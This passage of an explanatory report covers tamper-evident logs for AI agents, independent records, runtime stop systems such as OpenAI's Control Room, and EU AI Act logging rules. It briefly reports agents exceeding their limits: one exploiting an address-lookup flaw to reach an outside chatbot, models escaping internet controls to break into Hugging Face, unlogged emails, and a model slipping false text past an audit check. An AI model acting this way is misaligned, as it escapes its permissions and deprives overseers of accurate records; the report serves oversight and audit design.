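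None of this stops the organisation that holds the key from rewriting its own log. The shop could do so the night before an audit and sign the log again. To make such a rewrite detectable, it can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, a practice called *anchoring*. If the shop sent 73b5 to its auditor on the day, neither the rewritten log, which ends in 90fa, nor the truncated one would match. When Tallam added periodic signed statements of the latest hash, detection rose from 88.2% to 100%.

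*NovaFabric* credits Haber and Stornetta with the idea of linking hashes to time-stamp documents. Its best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. NovaFabric gives each agent run a signature and a timestamp from an outside service.

Anchoring also exposes a company that keeps two versions of its log, one for the auditor and one for the insurer. Each version is a valid chain, so checking either alone finds no problem. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, their system detected all of these forks with anchoring and none without it.

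Their system groups entries into batches and publishes one short hash per batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They measured the computing charge on a test network and projected the price. If the shop handles 10,000 tickets a week with four entries each, their figures imply the following costs:

| Entries per published hash | Average time to fill a batch | Weekly cost, low-fee network | Weekly cost, main Ethereum network |
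|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 minutes | $9.18 | $27,540 |
| 100 | 25 minutes | $0.92 | $2,754 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 hours | $0.09 | $275 |

The second column shows how long someone who controls the log has to rewrite new entries before the hash goes out. The shop may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that for two parties with an agreed auditor, a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler. They think a blockchain is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust. They did not test the alternatives side by side.

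These protections barely slow the agent. Recording an event with all of them switched on took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it triggered the signing of a batch, but a company could sign batches in the background. The workloads were mostly synthetic, with a small check on 38 events from real coding runs. An agent's step takes at least a tenth of a second, so speed is no longer a good reason to leave these protections out.

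Append-only storage refuses changes and deletions, so it can prevent losses that hashes would only reveal. Schneier and Kelsey mention a printer that Cliff Stoll attached to a networked computer because an intruder can't edit paper remotely. Today a company might use cloud storage that locks each file for a fixed period, but someone still administers that storage. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the company runs the append-only log itself, an auditor still has to trust the company.

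### Events that never reached the log

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures, chains and published hashes cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose a support agent sends two emails in a week, both with approval, and logs them. If it also sent a third without approval and never logged it, the log, its signatures and its published hash would be identical. No check that uses only these can distinguish the two cases.

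A mail gateway's record can show emails that are missing from an agent's log, because the agent doesn't write the gateway's record. In Zhao's worked example, which uses invented records, a firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three such emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao therefore classes that email as "undecidable" and recommends that the gateway record which program sent each message.

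A claim about an agent is easier to disprove than to confirm, as the same example shows. If one external email has no match in a complete list of approvals, the claim "a person approves every external email" is false. To confirm the claim, an auditor needs an independent record that would have captured every external email, and an approval for each one.

Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Records also had gaps without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and asks the model for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of its 28 runs with one model lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in those records looked wrong.

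Careful reading misses many alterations, so it is a poor substitute for comparing a record with a second one. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. The model that best distinguished altered records from clean ones flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Human readers, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%.

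They then kept a separate ledger outside the harness, recording all traffic to and from the model and every process the agent started. A program compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything only in the ledger had been omitted from the record, and anything only in the record had been invented or changed. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records, until the researchers exempted more kinds of text that harnesses legitimately add.

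A model that was given the rules and asked to get false text past the check succeeded in 35 of 100 attempts, each time by repeating a genuine sentence from the record. A one-line change that let each genuine sentence count only once stopped all 50 attempts in a second round.

The shop could do something similar before any dispute arises by comparing its agent's log with the mail server's every few minutes. An email missing from the agent's log is a sign that the agent has found a way around its official tool. If the shop notices within minutes, it can block the agent's account at the mail server before the agent sends another. The comparison then serves as a monitor as well as an audit, so it has to meet the same timing condition as any other monitor.

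### Guessing the text behind a hash

Some designs protect privacy by storing hashes in place of text, as Ojewale and colleagues' library does by default for requests and responses. Nobody can calculate the text from its hash, but anyone can guess the text, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. This is easy when the message is short or predictable, but hopeless when it is long and unusual.

The customer number in the support example has five digits, so there are only 100,000 possibilities. A UK mobile number has nine digits after the opening 07, which gives a billion possibilities. A good graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could test every possible number of either kind in about a second. Names and email addresses take longer to list, but someone who suspects that a record concerns Dana Reyes needs only one guess. A standard reply such as "Your refund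 has been approved" is just as easy to recognise.

Chaining doesn't prevent guessing, because the log stores the previous hash beside each entry and the guesser can include it. A better method mixes a secret key into the hash, so that only the shop, which has the key, can test guesses. EU data protection law treats information as personal if someone could reasonably link it back to an individual, so hashing a phone number does not take it outside the law.

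Hashes can also reveal deleted contents. The design in *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of old entries and later erases them. The chain still verifies because it covers hashes of the contents, not the encrypted contents. The paper describes the erased contents as unrecoverable, which is true of a long message. But if the remaining hash is a plain one, anyone with the log can recover a phone number by hashing possible numbers until one matches.

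### What each measure does against each adversary

The table compares the measures against four kinds of adversary: an intruder who breaks into the log store, a user who gives the agent false information or later denies having written something, an agent that leaves events out or invents them, and a deployer who wants its own log to look better.

| Measure | Intruder | User | Agent | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
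| Hash chain alone | Exposes careless edits | No help | No help | No help |
| Signing key on a separate machine | Exposes rewriting, but not always truncation | No help | Stops it from rewriting old entries | No help |
| Latest hash sent to an outside party | Exposes changes to anything already covered | Shows that the entry predates the dispute | Exposes changes to old entries, not omissions | Exposes changes to anything already covered |
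| Append-only storage | Works unless the intruder becomes its administrator | No help | Stops it from changing old entries | Works only if someone else administers it |
| Matching against an independent record | Exposes changes that the other record contradicts | May contradict a denial | Exposes omissions and inventions | Works only if someone else holds the other record |

None of these measures detects a false statement by a user. If a stranger falsely writes "this is my new address", a well-protected log will preserve that sentence exactly as written.

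The choice of second record depends on whether the agent or the deployer is being checked. The mail server's log is a good check on the shop's agent, which can't edit it. But the shop owns the server, so a customer in a dispute with the shop would want a record from another organisation, such as the recipient's mail provider or the company that supplies the model. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls and found that every one matched their own ledger exactly. A provider's copy is less reassuring when the dispute is about whether the provider's model was at fault.

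## Approval before release and control during operation

A company that wants an independent record of its agent's actions has to arrange for one before a dispute begins. Several proposals would require such arrangements before an AI system can be used. These requirements belong to a *pre-deployment regime*, the rules and checks a system must satisfy before release. A *runtime regime* consists of the rules and checks that apply while the system operates.

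### An audit modelled on company accounts

Falco and colleagues proposed three requirements for automated systems. Before a system went into use, its developers would list the harms it might cause, rate each by probability and severity, and document how they had reduced it. While it ran, the system would keep an audit trail. It would also have to follow the rules of the place and industry it worked in. For example, a robot in an assisted-living home might fall under both the city's privacy rules and health-care regulation.

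An independent auditor would check all this against rules with two results, compliant or non-compliant. This proposal is modelled on financial auditing. The United States adopted common accounting principles in 1973, and its securities regulator made listed companies follow them in less than 18 months. Falco and colleagues argue that people trust audited accounts as a result, despite frauds such as Enron.

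Falco and colleagues suggest that insurers, courts and government agencies insist on the audit. In one of their examples, a garage repairs a self-driving car's flat tyre, the repair throws off the sensors, and the car crashes. An insurer would need to know who had worked on the car, so it might refuse to cover a fleet that kept no such record. A court might decide that reasonable care requires a person in the front seat who can take over, and hold liable any company that did not have one. Agencies could fine firms or shut them down, but Falco and colleagues would start with incentives such as tax benefits while regulators learn about the risks.

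A yes-or-no rule works much better for checking that a system keeps its logs for six months than for checking that it treats distressed customers safely, and Falco and colleagues leave writing the rules to later work. They accept that developers often cannot define every situation a system might meet, and suggest stress tests where this is a problem. They also recognise that an auditor may be tempted to please the client, and propose licences that a dishonest auditor could lose. Ben Shneiderman, the paper's second author, said in the University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits* that the framework would need testing and refinement.

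### A score that grants permission

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a score for deciding whether a particular hospital may switch a system on, which an audit report doesn't settle. The AI Deployment Authorisation Score applies to one use of a model in one place, so a regulator might approve a model for booking appointments but refuse it for deciding which patients to see first. The assessor describes the deployment by its model, data, permitted actions, human supervision, shutdown mechanisms and intended use, and checks that all the required evidence exists. The assessor then uses tests and documents to produce five scores from 0 to 100, each with a confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true score).

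Suppose a hospital wants an agent to send patients their test results. The numbers below are invented.

| Dimension | What it covers | Score (range) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | 82 (76–88) | 70 |
| Alignment | Fit with human goals, professional norms and the law | 85 (80–90) | 70 |
| Externality | Effects on third parties, such as discrimination | 90 (84–96) | 60 |
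| Control | Whether people can override the system or shut it down | 74 (66–82) | 70 |
| Auditability | Completeness and integrity of the logs | 88 (83–93) | 75 |

The basic rule approves the deployment if every score reaches its own threshold, so the hospital would pass. The average of 84 isn't considered, so excellent logs can't make up for a bad off switch. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of each range must also exceed the threshold. The hospital would fail this test because its control score could be as low as 66. A middle outcome is approval with conditions, which might require that a person can veto each message.

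The minimum rule is the best part of the proposal, but Saparning gives no formula for any of the five scores and reports no trial. Two assessors could score the same off switch 60 and 80, and the hospital's permission would depend on which one it had hired. Saparning also defines Risk as the expected probability and severity of harm, which suggests that a high number is bad, but the rule rewards high numbers. The rule makes sense only if Risk and Externality are scored in reverse, with 100 as the safest score.

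An approved deployment gets a signed certificate with its scope, any conditions, an expiry date and a hash of the evidence. Saparning expects insurers to be the main enforcers, by refusing to cover systems without a valid certificate. The paper also says that a hash mismatch would expose a fake audit, which is too strong, because a report that was false from the start would still match its hash.

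Regulators could revoke the certificate after an incident or a significant change to the system. Revocation extends the scheme into operation, but it doesn't stop the software by itself. The agent would keep sending test results until someone at the hospital switched it off, unless the hospital had made it check the certificate before each message.

### Introducing a check in four steps

A check like that can also halt useful work if the rule behind it is badly written, so companies need a cautious way to introduce one. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a program that sits between an agent and its tools and answers each proposed action with allow, review or deny. A prohibition overrides every other rule, and an action that no rule covers goes to a person. They recommend four steps:

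1. *Observe*: the program records proposed actions in a standard form and blocks nothing.
2. *Shadow*: it also works out what it would have decided, and reviewers look at the cases where this differs from existing practice.
3. *Selective enforcement*: the company switches on narrow allow and deny rules for actions it understands well, and sends ambiguous kinds of action to review.
4. *Broad enforcement*: coverage grows once the company understands how the rules change decisions, how much work reviewers face and how it will handle incidents.

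In the second step, the shop might find that a rule holding every email with invoices would stop 400 emails a week, nearly all harmless. It could then rewrite the rule to hold only emails to an address that isn't on file.

Nothing stops a harmful action during the first two steps. A shadow run also can't show how the agent reacts to a refusal, because no action is refused. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents to take paths nobody anticipated. For actions that can't be undone, the shop would do better to require a person's approval from the first day and use the shadow period to learn which approvals it can safely drop.

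Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also tested how much work their program creates. They wrote 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, and two people judged each one without seeing the other's answers. The two agreed every time, on 80 actions to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. The program never allowed an action that they would have stopped, but it sent 30 actions to review that they would have allowed:

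```
actions sent to review:         20 + 30 = 50 of 150
reviews that people wanted:     20 / 50 = 40%
```

If the shop's agent proposed 1,000 actions a day with this mix, 333 would go to reviewers. At three minutes each, that is nearly 17 hours of work a day, 10 of them spent on actions that should have gone ahead without review. A real shop would probably have a larger share of routine actions, so reviewers would have less to do.

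The rules seem to be at fault. Two widely used policy engines, OPA and Cedar, also made 30 errors on the same cases, all unnecessary reviews. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, sent only 24 actions to review and also allowed nothing that the two people would have stopped. That is a good result, although it should have refused three of the 24, and the test was small.

Approval gates become less effective when the review queue is too long. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues expect overloaded teams to bypass the gate or approve requests mechanically. They want companies to measure the share of unnecessary reviews, the waiting time, the load on each reviewer and the reasons that keep recurring. A company could also set limits on these figures as a condition for moving to the next step.

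### OpenAI's rules from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, combines rules for approval and runtime control. According to a Japanese press report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the company divides a model's life into three stages. A model moves to the next stage only after a review of the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

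| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic classifiers, monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | The same training and classifiers, plus investigations afterwards |

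Research relies on isolation because OpenAI does not believe that training a model to behave well is enough, at present, to prevent harm.

The company also wants *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk a system poses. The aviation and nuclear industries use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls them an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. Six weeks later, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*, the company was requiring an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The documents it approves today may therefore be much weaker than those used in aviation.

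OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that those jobs also have to go through. When a researcher starts a job, Control Room gives it a number. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the server running the model, which checks that the job still has permission. If a person or a monitoring program orders a stop, Control Room marks the number as terminated and the server refuses the job's further requests. OpenAI put the check at the servers because researchers constantly rewrite their jobs' code, while the servers work in a few uniform ways. If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests.

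A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this shortcut in 1975. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin when the order arrives, not when something goes wrong. They therefore cover only the last term in the timing condition, action. An incident on 20 September shows how much the other terms can matter. An agent on a training task found a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began examining the case three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its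 most capable models until 1 October.

If most of those two and a half hours were spent deciding what to do, a faster stop would have saved little time. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, which removes the wait for a decision. But if detection still took 15 minutes, an agent that took a step every five seconds would take 180 steps before the alarm and seven more before the stop. OpenAI has also run 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If a team of that size shared one job number, it could take 70,000 steps in the 35 seconds between the alarm and the stop.

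The stop cuts off the model's output, but CIOL notes that the rest of the job may keep running. A script the agent had already started, such as one copying files to another machine, might therefore finish. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many stops were false alarms.

Much of this regime covers training rather than deployment. Control Room handles research jobs such as training runs, tests and data processing. It can't halt a ChatGPT user's conversation or a customer's agent, and Raj reports that OpenAI has separate systems for taking down public models. Once a model is public, OpenAI relies on pre-release tests, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and investigations that can connect suspicious behaviour across accounts. The 35-second figure therefore doesn't indicate how quickly OpenAI could intervene in a case like Adam Raine's.

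### Two bills in Congress

OpenAI enforces these rules itself. An internal advisory group can examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Some members of the US Congress want the government to have that power. Two of their proposals were pending in December 2026. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside AI companies.

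Approval before release has the advantage that someone has to say yes at a clear point, but for some harms that point comes too late or never. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model mainly responsible, so a requirement triggered by release would not have applied to it. Evaluators inside the company would at least have had a chance to find the weakness in the controls.

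How much outside evaluators find depends on what the company lets them see. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it did so under political pressure and linked the step to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. Evaluators may also grow close to the staff they work beside, whereas a regulator deciding on an application can keep its distance. The two approaches could be combined by including the evaluators' findings in the application.

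### Whether checks before release can be enough

The case for controlling agents while they run often starts from the claim that no check before release can be sufficient:

1. An agent's behaviour depends on the context it meets in use.
2. Tests before release cover only a few of those contexts.
3. A single action can do serious harm.
4. Therefore, checks before release cannot keep harm acceptably low on their own.

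Kaptein and colleagues defend the first premise by pointing out that an agent whose path varies from run to run has no single behaviour to verify. This is true of what an agent chooses to do, but less so of what it can do. If the shop gives its agent no email tool and no way to run code, the agent can't send an email in any context. Developers can establish such limits before release, and the limits hold until someone changes the agent's permissions.

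The second premise can be put in numbers. Suppose the shop runs 10,000 test tickets and finds no leaks. A standard rule of thumb says that after n independent tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n:

```
highest plausible leak rate:  3 / 10,000 = 0.03%
at 10,000 tickets a week:     0.03% × 10,000 = 3 leaks a week
```

To be equally confident of less than one leak a year, the shop would need about 1.56 million tests without a failure. Even that assumes the test tickets resemble the real ones, including those written by people trying to trick the agent.

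OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use by its own staff of a model trained to work on long tasks produced new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

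This is evidence for the second premise, but it also partly counters it. Testers can search for failures deliberately instead of sampling contexts at random, and they can replay records of real use, as OpenAI does with past sessions of its coding assistant before giving a new model to staff. A good search can find a rare failure in far fewer than a million attempts. But replays mostly catch failures that resemble old ones, and collecting the records requires running a model in real conditions first.

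The third premise holds for the email with the invoices, but not for the lender's messages that slowly become harassment, or for a wrong database entry that the shop can correct overnight. Even when harm builds slowly, the shop has to watch the agent after release to correct it, so the argument depends less on this premise than it seems to. The premise mainly determines whether the shop has to intercept actions or can review them later.

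The argument needs a premise about how much risk is acceptable. Regulators approve medicines and aircraft after a limited number of tests because they judge the remaining risk to be worth taking. Checks before release are probably enough for an agent that tells customers a shop's opening hours, since three mistakes a week would be tolerable, but they are not enough for an agent that can send out customer records or pay out money.

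### Whether runtime control has to be built in first

Supporters of approval before release can reply that runtime control works only if someone built it in beforehand. Control Room can't stop a job that has no number. A policy engine can check only the steps that pass through it, and nobody can recover log entries that the system never wrote.

A control has to be in place before the action it is meant to stop, but it can be added long after the agent's release. The shop can put a check on its mail server months after the agent goes live, and the first of the four steps in *VeriWeave Govern* works on an agent that is already running. OpenAI rebuilt its own research systems after the Hugging Face break-in, and it added blocks at two independent layers after the September incident.

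Some properties are much harder to add later. OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor, for instance whether a model that intends to cheat writes this in its reasoning. This depends on how OpenAI trained the model, and the shop can't change it by installing better software.

A review before release should therefore test the runtime controls as well as the model. The reviewer could order a stop and time it, delete a log entry and see whether anyone notices, and send a surge of flags to see when the review queue breaks down. A measured stopping time would be a much firmer basis for Saparning's Control score than a document describing the off switch. Falco and colleagues' auditors could use the same tests, since each has a clear pass or fail result.

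### Twenty controls, and whom they work against

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of governing *inference*, the running of a trained model to produce output, covering monitoring, verification and enforcement. It rates fifteen as resting on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. This rating shows only that the underlying technology exists, not that it is good enough for a regulator to rely on. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one point on the other two, which is reasonable agreement on a small sample.

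Ansari also considered whom each control would work against, combining three levels of capability with four roles (the developer, the deployer, the user, and someone who modifies the model). The controls are ready only for a deployer who cooperates and users of low to medium capability. None is adequate against a highly capable state-level deployer, which runs the machines and so can lie about which model is answering or defeat the technical checks meant to verify the model's identity. Most protections for logs also fail against a deployer unless an outsider holds part of the record.

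A business that wants to control its own agent is a cooperative deployer and can buy most of what it needs, so this is less discouraging for the shop than it sounds.

Openly released models are harder to control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can download and deploy the model. They can also fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples, and Ansari finds that this removes the controls built into the model. The developer cannot ban these users or refuse their requests, because their copies do not run on its servers. If a regulator revoked the model's certificate, insurers and hospitals might respect that, but the copies would still run.

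Controls outside the model can still work when the model is open. The shop could run an open model behind the same policy engine, with the same log and mail server check. Someone who downloads the model to commit fraud will not set up these controls, so other organisations would have to supply the control.

Some researchers want cloud companies to identify customers who train large models, and Ansari thinks the idea could extend to inference. Extending it would be harder because a training run is one long job for an identifiable customer, while inference consists of many small, often automated requests. Monitoring those requests would also intrude much further on users' privacy. And small, efficient models can run on a person's own computer, with no cloud company involved.

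The remaining option is to put controls in the systems an agent acts on, though these protect only the organisations that have them. A bank can hold a suspicious payment whichever model requested it, and the spam filter on the Philadelphia police website would also have caught the false tip if it had come from an open model.

Laws that select models by the amount of computing used to train them leave another gap, because a smaller model can become more capable when it is run for longer or used to sample many answers. These laws could miss such a model, and if the model is open, there may be no later chance to correct the mistake. The developer of an open model should therefore fine-tune a copy to remove the safeguards, test that copy with the tools and computing power a determined user could afford, and base the release decision on the results.

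## What current law requires of AI logs

No law requires the shop to adopt most of the designs described so far. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring logs, but only for *high-risk* systems. These are systems meant for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as filtering job applications or scoring credit, and systems that serve as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices.

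Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* warns developers that their agent is "probably high-risk". That is fair for an agent that filters CVs or prices insurance, but the Act's high-risk list doesn't include customer support or general conversation, so the logging duties probably wouldn't have covered the shop's email, Adam Raine's chats or the Tumbler Ridge account.

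### Seven articles of the AI Act

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Record |
| 13 | Provider | Explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs | Record |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Prevention |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Record |
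| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, suspend it if it seems to present a risk, and keep logs for at least six months | All three |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance after release | Detection |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, investigate them and correct the fault | Record, then prevention of a repeat |

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation.

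Article 14 is the only one of the seven that is mainly about prevention. The provider must design the system so that a person can watch it in use, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The article doesn't set a time limit for halting. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this oversight to competent people. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

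Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This helps preserve the faulty version for the kind of replay the bank needed in the mortgage example.

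Articles 19 and 26 cover only the logs that the provider or deployer controls. If the maker of a recruitment tool rents a language model from another company, that company is neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, so the two articles don't require it to keep its own logs for six months.

### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the duties for high-risk AI systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July. Guides written that spring, including Help Net Security's, therefore give the wrong date for the postponed duties.

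| Duties | Listed uses, such as recruitment | Safety components in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | Not postponed by name | Not postponed by name |

The amendment gives two reasons for the delay: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

The monitoring and incident reporting duties in the table's second row appear to be in force, but they probably cover almost no systems yet, because the article that defines which systems are high-risk is among those postponed. The amendment sets a deadline of 2 September 2027 for the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which suggests that lawmakers expect the duties to have practical effect from December that year.

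An exemption for older systems could have a larger effect than the delay. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a recruitment tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Products built on language models change often, so each may not stay exempt for long. But the amendment does not specify whether a new prompt or a replacement model counts as a significant change.

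The amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI, order a company to retain data needed for an investigation. This power applies mainly where one company makes both the model and the system built on it. Such an order could require the company to keep logs for longer than six months, but it can't restore logs the company has already deleted.

### Where the standards stand

A provider can try to satisfy Article 12 in its own way or follow a *harmonised standard*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks a published standard against the Act and then lists it in the Official Journal. Providers that follow a listed standard are presumed to comply.

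Two standards on logging are in preparation. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes how to build a logging system, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, ties that work to the Act. In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC plan to publish *prEN 18229-1* (2026) on 30 May 2027. That would leave about six months before the December deadline for the Commission to check and list the standard and for providers to do any rebuilding. To save time, the two bodies decided in 2025 that a standard with a positive result at the comment stage could skip its final vote, and any comments would then go into the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*,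 2025). A weakness that someone points out now could therefore remain in the first version that companies follow.

So far the Commission has listed one standard under the Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), published on 2 December, identifies it as EN 18286, which covers quality management. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also describes EN 18286 as published and the logging standard as still under development.

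The European draft would make some of the Act's duties more demanding. If a harm is irreversible, the provider would have to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it, which could be much longer than six months. The draft also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, which for the shop would include an approval that never arrived.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. The draft calls for logging during normal operation, during automated monitoring and whenever a person intervenes, which would bring human decisions into the log. Much of the information to be logged concerns errors, such as error codes, retries and recovery steps, none of which appeared in the shop's log. A provider that followed only the error-logging part would have a detailed record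 of every crash but very little about the email.

### Article 12 applied to recruitment

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and an annex on documentation into a checklist for recruitment software, with 94 requirements and 488 questions. They consider a hypothetical tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, while a recruiter makes the final decision. They have not yet tested the checklist empirically.

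One question on Article 12 is which outputs or patterns the provider treats as signs that the system may present a risk. Punzi and colleagues give the example of systematically rejecting applicants from certain linguistic backgrounds. The evidence could include logs of inputs and outputs, bias checks on the results, and automatic alerts when a fairness measure crosses a threshold.

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications in a week, 100 of them from people writing in a second language.

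| Applicants | Number | Shortlisted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Second language | 100 | 10 | 10% |

If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap this large would appear by chance only about one week in 50. An alert after the first week would be reasonable, and the employer could have a person reread the rejected CVs before filling the jobs. An employer with 50 applications a week would need about ten weeks to collect the same evidence, even if it kept the same kind of logs, and by then it would probably have hired someone.

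The gap might also have an innocent explanation, such as the jobs requiring fluent writing. The alert is a reason to look at the CVs but does not prove discrimination.

Calculating the rates requires knowing which applicants belong to which group, and a list of scores doesn't show this. The 2026 amendment lets providers, and in some cases deployers, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

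The other two purposes of Article 12 require different entries. To monitor the system after release, the provider would want to compare scores over months and across employers, so each entry needs to include the model version. To monitor the system in use, the employer, as deployer, would want to know how often recruiters depart from the ranking. If they accept it 99 times out of 100, they are probably providing little of the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

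Punzi and colleagues are most concerned that a provider renting a closed model gets only general information about it, because the Act reserves the detailed documentation for regulators. If the maker changes the model, the recruitment scores may shift without any change to the provider's own software. The provider could log the shift but would struggle to explain it.

To address this, the Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on information and technical access. Punzi and colleagues discuss such agreements as a way to fill the gap. The 2026 amendment makes breaching this duty punishable by a fine, which should give a small provider somewhat more leverage over a large supplier.

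### What Article 12 leaves undecided

The recruitment tool could record the same rejection in either of these ways:

```
Short entry
2027-12-06 10:14  applicant=3381  score=0.41

Long entry
2027-12-06 10:14  applicant=3381  score=0.41
  job=J-207  model=ranker-4.2  prompt=v9  cutoff=0.55
  cv=stored copy  reviewer=R-16  decision=reject  override=no
```

Both log entries are recorded automatically. The long entry would let an investigator rerun the score, check the cutoff and question the reviewer, while the short one shows little more than the applicant's score of 0.41. A provider could argue that the short entry complies because Article 12 lists no fields for recruitment systems. A regulator could answer that it doesn't help anyone identify a risk, which is one of the article's purposes. The regulator has the better case, but Article 12 doesn't specify how much more the entry needs.

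Article 12 sets the minimum log contents for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Its logs must cover the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. These records would help a person whom the police stopped because of a false match. They would help much less with a missed match, because the article doesn't require the system to keep images that matched nobody.

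Article 12 also does not mention tamper evidence. According to a Help Net Security article, a log has zero value as evidence if someone could have silently altered it and its owner can't show otherwise. The article's author builds a tool that signs agent logs, and "zero" is too strong, since an investigator can still compare an unsigned log with a second record. But the possibility of undetected changes does weaken a log as evidence, and a provider could meet the wording of Article 12 while storing its logs in a file that any of its engineers can edit.

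CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a sample of the European draft, lists a clause on log protection beside storage and privacy. Elsewhere the draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". If the clause uses "integrity" in that sense, providers will need an independent record to compare their logs against, as well as a hash chain.

Until the standard is final, a provider could reasonably start from the long entry and store a copy of the latest hash with an outside party. Both measures are cheap, and the fine for breaking the logging rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

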